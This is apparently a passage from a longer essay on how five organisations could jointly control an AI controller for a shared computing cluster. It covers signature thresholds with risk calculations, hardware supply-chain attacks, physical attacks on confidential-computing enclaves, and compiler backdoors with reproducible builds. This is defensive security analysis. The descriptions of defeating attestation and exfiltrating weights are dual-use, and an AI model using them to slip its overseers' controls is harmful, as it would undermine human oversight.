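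In the running example, the five set up a new company and give each member one voting share. A transfers the cluster, the code, the weights and the necessary licences to this company, then operates the controller under contract. A person harmed by one of the controller's decisions can sue the company. Brensing proposes a related structure in which an AI system acts through an operating company with a fixed purpose, under a holding company that humans control and that carries the ultimate liability. He wants this structure to give AI systems a limited legal personality. The five don't need that, because their company owns the controller as property. Their company needs insurance or reserves, since someone who sued it when it had no money would recover little.

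The company's articles should set the same voting thresholds as the machines. If the articles let three members make a decision that requires four signatures on the machines, the three could go to court to make a fourth sign. If the machines accept three signatures when the articles require four, the fourth member finds out about a change only after it has happened.

### Counting votes or counting contributions

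Forethought's project and Intelsat tie votes to investment. Under that rule, A would have half the votes in the earlier example, because its machines were worth 40 units a year to it and those of the other four were worth 10 each. A could block every decision and would need only one ally to win any simple-majority vote, so B to E would have given their machines to a system that A still dominated.

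Bostrom's share classes suggest a solution, since they partly separate a share's claim on profits from its votes. A can have a larger share of the pooled computing time, worth 44 units compared with 14 for each of the others, and still have one vote. But the other four could then vote to take A's extra time away, so the articles should guarantee each member's share of the benefits and require that member's consent to reduce it.

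### The arithmetic of a threshold

How many of the five should have to approve a decision? Suppose that each has a 10% chance of being corrupted, which here means that someone has bribed, hacked or coerced it into signing whatever they want. Suppose also, as a separate problem, that each has a 10% chance of being unavailable when the others need its signature. These rates are invented. If the members fail independently, the chance that at least m of them fail is

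P(at least m fail) = Σ C(5, j) · 0.1ʲ · 0.9⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to 5

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of five. Under a k-of-5 rule, corrupted members can act alone if at least k are corrupted, and no decision is possible if at least 6 − k are unavailable. For 3-of-5, both require three failures:

10 × 0.001 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.00001 = 0.00856, or 0.86%

The first two columns of figures below give the results for independent failures. The last two give the chance that corrupted members can act without the others when failures are correlated. In the first correlated case, three members are such close allies that they are either all corrupted or all honest. In the second, there is a 2% chance that a shared supplier corrupts all five at once. Each member's overall risk of being corrupted is still 10% in both cases.

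| Rule | Corrupted members can act alone | No decision possible | Corrupted can act alone: three allies | Corrupted can act alone: shared supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 10.9% | 7.5% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

If the owners' failures are independent, requiring four signatures instead of three makes a takeover about 19 times less likely and a deadlock about 10 times more likely. Requiring all five protects almost perfectly against corruption, but the owners would be unable to act 41% of the time.

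The real risk of deadlock is higher, because a corrupted member can also refuse to sign. If corruption and unavailability are independent, each member is honest and available 81% of the time. There would then be too few such members to reach the threshold 5.1% of the time under 3-of-5, 24% under 4-of-5 and 65% under 5-of-5.

Correlation raises the risk of a takeover most under the 3-of-5 rule. If three members are close allies, the risk rises from 0.86% to 10%, because whoever corrupts the alliance has all the signatures needed. Requiring a fourth signature lowers it to 1.9%, because the attacker then also needs a member outside the alliance. Requiring more signatures barely helps against the shared supplier, because the risk can't fall below the 2% chance that the supplier itself is corrupted.

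Forethought picks its founders partly because five of them already share sensitive intelligence, the rest have power over the semiconductor supply chain, and a small group can agree faster. These reasons are sensible, but they produce a group of allies whose failures would probably be correlated. Nine signatures from such a group may therefore provide only as much assurance as a considerably smaller number of signatures from independent principals.

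Before admitting a member, the five should ask who funds it, whose laws it is subject to and who made the device that holds its key. If B, C and D all depend on grants from the same government, they may vote as a bloc. The five could then replace one of them or set the threshold above three votes. They should also buy key devices from several manufacturers so that, under a 4-of-5 rule, none supplies more than three members.

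### Separate thresholds for stopping, running and changing

A single threshold has to be a compromise, because a failed vote has different consequences for different decisions. If the five can't agree on an upgrade, the controller keeps running the old version, and they can try again next week. If they can't agree to stop a controller that is wiping out members' data, waiting a week may be too late. Approving an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time, while approving a malicious change to the model could benefit one party for years before anyone noticed.

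Stopping should therefore need few signatures, and the five members choose a 2-of-5 rule. If one signature were enough, there would be a 41% chance that a corrupted member could halt the cluster alone, and even an honest member might threaten a stop to extract concessions. Requiring two signatures lowers the chance that corrupted members could halt the cluster to 8.1%, and the chance that too few members are available to order a stop is only 0.05%. Even if corrupted members refuse to help, two honest members are available about 99.4% of the time.

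They choose 4-of-5 for any change to the weights, the code or the rules that the controller follows. An 8.1% chance of deadlock is tolerable here, because nothing gets worse while a change waits. An urgent security repair is an exception, but two members can stop the controller until four have approved the repair. The five reject 5-of-5 because it would give each of them, including A, a veto over every improvement. Reducing a member's guaranteed share of computing time is the one change that needs the affected member to be among the four. (Changes to the membership or to the thresholds themselves raise further problems, which come up once joint control is under way.)

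Running the controller falls in between, so the five choose a 3-of-5 vote to restart it after a stop and to give the operator routine instructions. Ordinary allocations need no vote, as long as the model stays within the agreed rules.

A could block a stop order by cutting the building's connection to the outside. Bostrom's regular messages solve this because the machines can detect when messages are missing. However, a member who is on holiday then counts as voting to stop. If the controller needed messages from four members, there would be an 8.1% chance of it halting because two were unavailable. The five members require messages from only three each week, which reduces that chance to 0.86%. If A cuts the connection, only its own message can arrive, and the controller stops within a week.

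| Decision | Signatures needed | What happens if too few sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the controller | 2 of 5 | It keeps running |
| Keep it running from week to week | 3 of 5 | It stops |
| Restart it, or give the operator routine instructions | 3 of 5 | It stays stopped, or the old instructions stand |
| Change the weights, code or rules | 4 of 5 | The old version stays in place |
| Reduce a member's guaranteed share | 4 of 5, including that member | The share stays as it is |

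Two corrupted members could still stop the controller every time the other three restarted it. The five accept this because the two can only cause disruption, and everyone can see who signed. No voting rule can prevent A from cutting the power while the machines are in its building.

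## Establishing trust in the hardware

The model and the program that counts the members' signatures both run on hardware that someone could alter. An altered machine could accept two signatures where the rule requires four, or copy the weights to an outsider, and the five members might never notice.

Security researchers have broken the protections on a lot of commercial hardware, so its weaknesses are well documented. There is less evidence for remedies. Most of it consists of proposals that nobody has built at scale, and the rest is calculations.

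The five need more confidence in the controller's own machine than in the many machines that run members' jobs. A bad chip in the controller's machine could change who controls the cluster. A bad chip in one of the others could spoil or leak members' jobs, but it wouldn't have that effect.

### Before the machine arrives

The five buy new machines for the controller, so that B to E don't have to worry about the history of A's existing machines. Someone could still compromise a new machine at any of five stages.

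| Stage | What an attacker could do | What it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Weaken a circuit, or the standard it follows | Every chip of that design |
| Fabrication | Alter the chip while the factory makes it | A batch or a production line |
| Assembly | Fit a different or additional part to the board | A batch or a single order |
| Shipping | Open the crate and swap or add a part | One delivery |
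| Installation | Do the same in the server room | One machine |

Tampering with a design can be very hard to prove. In *Part III* of a report series on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite speculation that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two US encryption standards. They add that such weaknesses might be even harder to spot in physical defences, which are a less mature science than cryptography.

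An attacker in the factory could build a back door into a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which determine how its transistors behave. Researchers have demonstrated such back doors. The chip's layout stays the same, so a standard optical inspection would not detect them.

The later stages need less skill. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small device that defeats the protections of current servers once someone has installed it inside. They list technicians with access to the racks and anyone who handles the machine in transit among the people who could install it.

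No single check covers all five stages. Comparing machines with one another won't reveal a flaw in the design, because every machine will have it. If someone tampered with one machine in its crate, a comparison would reveal it only if the inspectors happened to open that machine.

### Enclaves and the chip maker

Enclaves seem to make the last of these stages unnecessary, since they are meant to protect the controller even in A's building. People already risk money on this idea. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that nearly half of the blocks on the Ethereum blockchain now come from infrastructure that uses trusted computing of this general kind.

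But B still has to trust the company that made the chip, as with any attestation. Intel's two enclave products for servers are SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that attestation for both depends on a single component signed by Intel. Anyone who obtains the secret key inside that component can produce valid attestations for any software. B therefore relies on Intel to keep such keys safe, even from governments.

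Even with an honest manufacturer, a valid attestation may come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on a widely used way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. In the attack, the client checks a legitimate server but sends its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected products include the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The attack closely resembles Parno's cuckoo attack, in which an attacker uses a genuine chip to attest to a computer that doesn't contain it.

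### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

AMD's enclave product for virtual machines is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends similar protection to AI chips. Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone who can open a server for a few minutes can defeat these protections with cheap equipment.

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on an older type of memory | Under €50 |
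| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly Nvidia Confidential Computing | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and the server version of SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts |

The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, and SecurityWeek reported which products the attack breaks. Before TEE.fail, published price estimates for a comparable setup were about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues brought the price below $1,000 by buying second-hand equipment that hobbyists can use.

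The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign attestations for software running outside any enclave. They also ran AI workloads without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting another computer's attestation as their own.

DDRop is the first attack to tamper with data on an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading it, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). De Meulemeester and colleagues made a virtual machine with a back door report the measurement of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation. This worked even in TDX's stronger protection mode, although two of their other results worked only in the default mode. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. The researchers have published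 their designs and code, so reproducing the attack no longer takes much expertise.

The manufacturers don't dispute any of this, but they say their products aren't meant to prevent such attacks. In reply to Battering RAM and a related attack, Intel wrote that its memory encryption gives only limited protection against attackers with physical access. It planned no official vulnerability notice and advised customers to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. Intel (2025) announced that TEE.fail did not change this position. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin that credits some of the Battering RAM researchers, says that AMD plans no fix because the attack is outside its published threat model (the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand). SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both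 companies gave the same answer on DDRop, which no simple software patch can fix.

Chipmakers respond differently to attacks that don't require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers a software-only attack from April 2026 that also forged attestations on SEV-SNP. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability and published firmware updates. The distinction isn't absolute, since AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers fixes, as an additional precaution, for one flaw that does require physical access.

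This policy is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly worries about hackers. It is much less useful to B, because B is worried about A, and A owns the building. An enclave still protects the controller from an outsider who breaks in over the network and from an administrator at A who works remotely, but it gives little protection against someone at A who has basic tools and a few hours alone with the hardware.

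Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept attestations only from specific processors that they know to be in a secure place. The five can easily do this by recording the identity of the controller's processor when they install it and rejecting attestations from any other. This also stops the redirection that Sardar's team found, but it doesn't help if someone tampers with the machine later or had already extracted its key before it arrived.

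Manufacturers are starting to sell chips that resist physical attack. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a processor family with a second layer of silicon, full of sensors, bonded to the back. The chip will not start if someone removes or tampers with this layer. AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. These are small, specialised processors for uses such as defence and networking. One might eventually count signatures, but it could not run a large model.

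### Agreeing on a design

FlexHEGs are meant for parties who distrust each other from the start. A guarantee processor inside the tamper-proof enclosure monitors the AI chip and enforces the agreed rules. The parties still need a reason to trust the design itself, and Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to provide one.

**Reviewing an existing design** would be the cheapest and fastest option. But companies design commercial security chips for lower stakes and hurry them to market, and their customers are poorly equipped to judge how secure the chips are. The security features are also often hard to separate from the rest of a proprietary product. Openly published designs, such as the OpenTitan security chip, avoid many of these problems. They could still contain a subtle back door, so Aarne and Petrie want an international review that requires a justification for every design choice.

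**Designing new hardware together** makes a back door harder to introduce. If one party's engineers insist on an unusual circuit, the others can ask what it does better than the alternatives, and leave it out if nobody can say. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the enclosure, because mathematicians can prove things about a program or a chip's logic that they can't prove about a metal box. However, parties who already distrust each other have to work together for years.

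**Redundant designs** need less cooperation. Each of two rival blocs supplies its own guarantee processor, built to the same specification. Everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A back door in one chip is useless unless the other has a matching one. Countries outside both blocs can trust the device as long as they believe the two blocs aren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie suppose the extra chip might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

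The mechanism that compares the two outputs needs protection too, and both blocs have to trust whatever protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want to make one that the other can't open. They reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the processor and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

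Redundancy has a drawback that resembles the deadlock problem in voting. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of having put in a back door, independently of the other. An attacker needs both back doors to take over, so the chance of a takeover is 1%. But a single corrupt supplier can lock the device at any time by making its chip disagree, and there is a 19% chance that at least one is corrupt. With three chips and a majority rule, corrupt suppliers can take over or lock the device only if there are at least two of them, which has a 2.8% chance. The takeover risk is therefore between the 10% for one chip and the 1% for two.

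Redundancy also requires the outputs to match exactly. This is easy for a program that counts signatures, which gives the same answer on any working chip. It is much harder for a large model, because different AI chips round numbers slightly differently and the small differences can grow. In the running example, redundancy therefore suits the gateway that counts signatures better than it suits the model.

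None of these designs will be available soon. Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Part II* of the series that adding flexHEG hardware to all the leading AI chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. Even if a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, the new chips would have displaced the old ones around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Attaching the hardware to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could detach it more easily. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one version of this attached hardware in under two years.

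*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-level scale: currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering but no new research), requires R&D (plausible but has no working prototype) and speculative. The ratings for mechanisms that monitor computing show the general pattern.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main weakness |
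|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Cover one provider at a time, and no privately held machines |
| Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power and network use | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if it doesn't | No systematic tests against deliberate evasion |
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term | Customers can split their work between providers |
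| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Can't by itself tell AI training from, say, a climate simulation |
| Counting operations on the chip itself | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

FlexHEGs fall into the last row. Ansari notes that putting all enforcement in one guarantee processor makes it easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much this design would reduce performance. He also finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. The ones that work today mostly rely on an honest operator, and the five can't assume that A will be honest.

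He also argues that hardware for governing AI doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is how international nuclear inspections work. This standard suits joint owners who meet regularly and can stop the controller with two signatures. It helps them less if someone has already taken the weights out of the building before they find a broken seal.

### Watching the factory

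Trusting the design is not enough if the factory builds something different. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the main member states or both oversee production. Representatives, for example one from each major bloc, would be on site at all times, and cameras would run continuously. The manufacturing equipment might accept only the agreed design unless a representative authorised a change.

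Randomly chosen facilities, not run by the manufacturer, would test chips from each production line. Inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, far more thoroughly. They would try to provoke unexpected behaviour, check that the device disables itself when someone tampers with it, and image the chip in detail to compare it with the design. Customers would also receive randomly assigned devices, so that an attacker who corrupted a batch couldn't direct it to a particular customer.

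Five organisations that share a cluster can't station people in a chip factory, but they can follow the later measures of sealed packaging, random assignment and tests by people who didn't build the machine.

How much does the sampling achieve? If a factory makes n bad chips and inspectors sample each chip with probability p, the chance that they sample at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/1000 and n = 1000, the chance of sampling at least one bad chip is 63%. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote gives the same formula and result, but describes the formula as the chance that *none* is sampled, which is (1 − p)ⁿ, or 37%.) If the tests recognise only half of the bad chips they examine, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 39%.

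Sampling works well against an attacker who needs to corrupt many chips, such as one who wants to steal a tenth of the cluster's computing time. But Aarne and Petrie observe that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to get a powerful model out. For the five, the critical target is the single machine that runs the controller. If that machine contains eight bad AI chips and the rest of the factory's output is clean, there is a 0.8% chance that the sample included any of them. With one bad chip, the chance is 0.1%.

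### Deploying one machine at random

The five can do much better by sampling from the machines that might become the controller. They buy N identical machines, choose one at random to deploy, and inspect all the others.

Suppose that an attacker has corrupted m of the N machines, and that each inspection of a bad machine detects the problem with probability d. The attack succeeds only if the five happen to deploy a bad machine, which has probability m/N, and the inspectors then miss all of the other m − 1 bad machines:

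P(success) = (m/N) · (1 − d)ᵐ⁻¹

The attacker chooses m, the number of machines to corrupt. Corrupting more machines makes the five more likely to deploy a bad one, but also makes the inspectors more likely to find one. Going from m to m + 1 multiplies the attacker's chance of success by (1 − d)(m + 1)/m, which is greater than 1 only while m is less than (1 − d)/d. The table shows the attacker's best choice of m when the five buy 20 machines.

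| Chance that an inspection detects a bad machine | Attacker's best number of bad machines | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 5% |
| 50% | 1 or 2 | 5% |
| 20% | 4 or 5 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 or 10 | 19% |
| 5% | 19 or 20 | 38% |
| 0% | 20 | 100% |

Once inspections catch at least half of the bad machines, buying more machines helps but better inspection doesn't. Below that rate, better inspection helps a great deal. To bring the attacker's chance down to 5%, the five would need 78 machines at a detection rate of 10%, but only 20 at a rate of 50%. Inspectors can be thorough, even ruining a few machines by taking chips apart, because they never have to inspect the machine that goes into service.

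The calculation assumes that the inspectors have an independent chance of catching each bad machine. This is plausible for a part that someone added to a crate, which one inspector might overlook and another might see. It fails for a design flaw, or for a factory alteration that no available test can detect. All 20 machines could then be bad, and the inspectors would pass every one. Random deployment therefore defends against tampering with particular machines, but the five still need another reason to trust the manufacturer.

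If A learns in advance which machine the five will deploy, it can tamper with only that one and leave the other 19 alone. The five should therefore draw lots only after all the machines have arrived. Each member writes a number from 1 to 20 and seals it in an envelope. They open the envelopes together, add up the numbers and divide by 20, and the remainder determines the machine. As long as one member chose its number at random and kept it secret, the result is random, whatever the other four did.

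From then on, A mustn't be alone with the chosen machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues say someone can install their device in minutes, so leaving the machine unattended over lunch could undo the whole procedure. Members with opposed interests should stay with the machine until they have installed it and sealed its case.

The five will also want a spare, since machines fail. If they set aside two of the 20 at random and inspect the other 18, the chance that at least one of the two is bad and undetected rises to 10%, even when inspections catch half of the bad machines. They could instead buy a new batch when the first machine breaks, which is slower but keeps the risk for each machine at 5%.

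### Relying less on the chip

Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that all parties trust "a tall order", and doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. They emphasise that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. In a well-known precedent, American inspectors stationed outside a Russian missile factory for two decades X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked shipments from a plant in Utah. Neither side had to trust the other's equipment, because each could inspect what left the other's factory.

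A draft proposal called the Glass Perimeter applies this idea to data centres. Each side trusts only its own chips, and the two sides' electronics never touch. If B were checking A's building, it would work like this:

1. All data enters and leaves the building as light in optical fibres. At the boundary, a splitter, which is a piece of glass with no electronics, sends one copy on its way and another to a computer that B owns.
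2. B's computer calculates a hash of everything that leaves. It can send out only hashes and its signatures on them, and A checks each message before it goes, so B can't use the computer to smuggle out secrets.
3. Later, B picks some outputs to audit. A brings the original inputs and the weights into a sealed room, where A and B each repeat the calculation on their own computers.
4. If the result matches the recorded hash, the weights and inputs that A supplied really did produce that output. B's computer also checks that the output followed the rules, and only its signed verdict leaves the room.

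The number of audits needed depends on how much cheating B is willing to risk. If a fraction q of the outputs break the rules, the chance that n random audits all come out clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives q of roughly 3/n. After 300 clean audits, B can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the outputs broke the rules, however large the data centre is.

That is reassuring for a treaty on how states use their computers, but less so for a controller, where one crooked decision may be enough to do harm. If the controller makes 10,000 allocations a day and the members audit 300 at random, any particular allocation has a 3% chance of being checked. The five members can avoid this problem more easily than two states could, because allocating computing time takes far less computation than running the jobs. Their own computers in the sealed room could therefore repeat every decision.

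The scheme also depends on a complete perimeter. A hidden cable, a radio transmitter or an employee smuggling a disk would defeat it, so the five would have to inspect the building and keep watching it. The scheme detects a bad decision only afterwards, and repeating a calculation exactly can be difficult on AI chips. Many parts of the proposal still need extensive work. But the guards and cameras would be worth having in any case, because they make it much harder to open a server and attack the enclave inside.

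Another way to reduce the need to trust a chip is to use one too simple or too old to hide much. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, who study how to verify nuclear disarmament, built a prototype device for inspecting warheads around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. Its designers could hardly have foreseen this use, so they had no reason to plant a back door for it. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, while Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 80 billion, according to Ansari, which is too many for anyone to check one by one.

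Such a processor can't run the model and would be far too slow to hash a large file of weights. It could count votes, because the members can wait a few minutes to learn whether four of them have approved a change. The five would have to buy genuine old chips from sources that nobody could predict, since a chip made last year to look like one from 1975 would have none of these advantages.

### What the five install

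The five decide to run the gateway on two machines from different manufacturers. They buy 20 of each, choose one of each at random and inspect the rest. The cluster's other machines carry out a command only if both gateways have signed it, so no separate device has to compare the two outputs. If the inspections catch at least half of the bad machines and the two supply chains are independent, an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting each gateway and a 0.25% chance of corrupting both. A corrupt gateway could still halt the cluster by refusing to sign, but the members would notice and could replace it.

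The model needs a powerful AI server, and the five have no realistic second supplier for one. They also choose this server at random from a delivery of 20. Any of the other 19 that survive inspection can join the cluster and run members' jobs. A flaw that the manufacturer put in every chip would still get through. The five limit the damage by restricting the model to proposing allocations, which the gateways check against the agreed rules, and by repeating its decisions on their own computers.

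All of these machines go into a locked room with cameras that every member can watch. Opening the door requires people from two different organisations, one of which may be A.

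## Establishing trust in the software

The inspected machines will run whatever program someone loads onto them. A wrote the old controller and owns the tools that compiled it, so the five decide to write the gateway from scratch. Even then, B could read every line of the new source code and still not know whether the program in the locked room was compiled from it.

Programmers have used most of the remedies on real software, and researchers have measured how often some of them work. Applying them to the transfer of an AI controller is an extrapolation.

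### How a compiler can hide a back door

Thompson's altered compiler put a back door into the login program and into every new copy of itself, even though its source code was clean. Thompson explained how this is possible with a harmless example. Programs in the language C write special characters as short codes, such as \n for a new line. To add \v for a vertical tab, programmers first have to write the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source, because their current compiler rejects \v. Once they compile that source, the new compiler translates \v as 11. The source can then define \v as \v, and the number 11 no longer appears in it. Each compiler still builds the number into the next, and a back door can be passed on in the same way.

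Thompson did let others use his compiler, but only within his organisation. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time someone recompiled it. Its users noticed the growth and tinkered with the compiler until the self-copying part broke. Thompson wasn't sure they ever realised what they had found.

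Criminals have since used a simpler version of the attack. In 2015, according to Wheeler, they persuaded developers to use a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps. The security company FireEye estimated that the copy added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. A tampered compiler from A could add malicious code to the gateway in the same way.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's answer to Thompson is diverse double-compiling, which he developed from a suggestion by Henry Spencer. A has a compiler, C, and says it came from source code S. B brings a second compiler, T, that can compile the language S is written in. T(S) is the program that T produces from S.

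1. B compiles S with A's own compiler. If the result isn't identical to C, B doesn't yet know exactly how A built it and has to find out before going on.
2. B compiles S with the second compiler, which gives a new compiler, X = T(S).
3. B compiles S again, this time with X, which gives Y = X(S).
4. B compares Y with C bit by bit.

X and C contain different bytes, because two compilers rarely translate the same source in the same way. But if both are faithful translations of S, they must produce the same output from the same input. Step 1 showed that C compiles S into C, so X should also compile S into C. If C contains a back door that isn't in S, and T doesn't add the same one, then X and Y are both clean, and the comparison fails because Y doesn't match C.

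The procedure requires only that X and C produce identical files, and they are two translations of the same compiler. Wheeler complains that people keep misreading this as a claim that different compilers produce identical files.

He tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that he had deliberately corrupted, and the test detected the corruption. He also gave a formal proof and checked it with a separate tool. An attacker therefore has to break one of the proof's assumptions. The most important is that T contains nothing that recognises S and inserts a matching back door. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, without invalidating the result. B chooses T after A has supplied C, so A would have to guess which compilers to corrupt. A match shows only that C corresponds to S, so somebody still has to read S.

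Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of having corrupted any given second compiler in the right way. If B, C, D and E each repeat the test with a different, unrelated compiler, the probability that the back door goes undetected in all four tests is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. If all four compilers descend from a single compiler that the attacker had a 10% chance of corrupting, the probability rises to about 10%.

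The first public use outside Wheeler's own work had this weakness. Developers tested GNU Mes, a small C compiler, on three versions of the Linux operating system with three major releases of GCC, and got an identical file every time. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it increased confidence only to a limited extent, since all three systems used GCC and shared many other components. (The developers later added a different compiler, tcc.)

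### Building up from 357 bytes

The five could also avoid inheriting a compiler. Mes is part of an effort to build a whole operating system from a program small enough for a person to check by hand. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced that the project had reduced this starting program, called hex0, to 357 bytes.

The source code of hex0 is a list of two-digit numbers with comments. Hex0 removes the comments and turns each pair of digits into one byte. According to Guix, this makes the text and the finished program equivalent, and a patient reader can compare them byte by byte. Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, hex1, and several more steps lead to a simple compiler that can build Mes. Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C, builds a larger compiler, TinyCC, which leads to an old release of GCC and then to newer ones. People can read the source for each step, so a back door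 can't be hidden in an older compiler.

Some parts of the process still have to be taken on trust. When Guix made the announcement, a program of about 25 megabytes, roughly 70,000 times the size of hex0, still controlled the first builds. Guix said it wanted to remove this program. The steps also ran on an existing Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and on a processor that somebody else had made. Some packages, including those that need the Haskell compiler, apparently still depended on other ready-made programs.

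The gateway counts five signatures, so it doesn't need the speed that makes GCC valuable. The five can write it in plain C and compile it with one of the small compilers near the start of the chain, which leaves them much less code to read. In 2023 the chain worked only on the family of processors that Intel and AMD make, which suits the plan to run two gateways on machines from different manufacturers.

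### Five builds of one program

Next, the five members have to show that the running program came from the source they read. If the build is reproducible, each member can compile the source on its own machine and get an identical file, so they only need to compare hashes. If someone tampers with A's build machine, only A's hash changes. To get a bad program past all five, an attacker must corrupt every machine or something the machines share.

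Compiling the same source code twice can produce different bytes, because the output can depend on the time of the build, the order in which the computer lists its files, or the name of the folder. Reproducible builds are essential for enclaves, because an attestation contains a hash of the program, which is useful to a verifier only if they can connect it to readable source.

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested how often users can make this connection. They examined 115 enclave deployments and found that 88 didn't publish both source code and a reference to compare it with. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27:

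| Outcome | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Source code or reference missing | 88 |
| Both published, but the rebuilt hash didn't match or the build failed | 17 |
| Matched after the developers supplied unpublished details | 3 |
| Matched from public documentation alone | 7 |

So 91% were not reproducible. The enclave that the messaging app Signal uses for contact discovery was among the seven that matched without help. By contrast, Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private contracts, published its code but built an undisclosed key into the older, Intel-based version of its enclave. Outsiders can read that code but can't confirm that the enclave runs it, so they have to trust the developers.

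One of the three that needed help was Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, software for applications that several organisations run together. The researchers could reproduce its older version only after the developers told them which folder the developers had built it in. The newer version comes with full instructions, and the researchers reproduced it without help.

Most of the obstacles the researchers could explain were of this mundane kind, and better documentation would have removed many of them. Among projects outside universities, three of the seven that used tools designed for reproducible builds succeeded, compared with three of the 57 that named no particular build system. Most developers hadn't tried to make their builds reproducible. Only one of the 12 whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed called reproducibility a priority, although another described it as an assumption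 rather than a feature.

The five have an advantage over these projects because they can require reproducibility before anyone writes code. They should also keep a full record of the build. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes a reproducible program from a verifiable one. A program is verifiable only if a stranger who has only the published file can recover enough about its source and build environment to repeat the build. Without a full record, if the engineers who knew the right settings leave after three years, the gateway may still be reproducible in principle, but no member will be able to reproduce it.

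Somebody also has to rebuild the software. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that reproducible builds alone bring users no benefit, and that very few independent verifiers exist. One of them is at F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) describes a separate server that rebuilds apps after publication, compares them with the distributed versions and publishes the results, though it skips some apps that take too many resources. The five members can make rebuilding a condition of voting, so that none of them signs a hash it hasn't produced itself. *No Snake Oil* (2026) mentions CHAINIAC, an update system that also relies on a group to verify builds.

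The software that runs the model is much larger than the gateway and has many components from outside suppliers, any one of which could make the build unrepeatable. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a substitute for a repeatable build. Its tool compiles a program inside an enclave and records the source, the components, the build tools and the hash of the result. The chip then signs an attestation that includes a hash of this record. A verifier can check the signature and a few hashes without building anything.

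This saves effort but relies on the chip maker, and Arko and Asad do not cover physical attacks by whoever houses the machine. A's old building would therefore be a poor place for such a build. The five could run it at B's site with an engineer from C watching, and reserve five separate builds, which are cheaper and stronger, for the gateway.

### Why the gateway stays small

These methods connect a program to its source code but do not show whether that code is any good. The members have to read the code to judge that, so they keep the gateway's code short. The gateway checks and counts signatures, compares hashes with an approved list, and tests each proposed allocation against the agreed rules.

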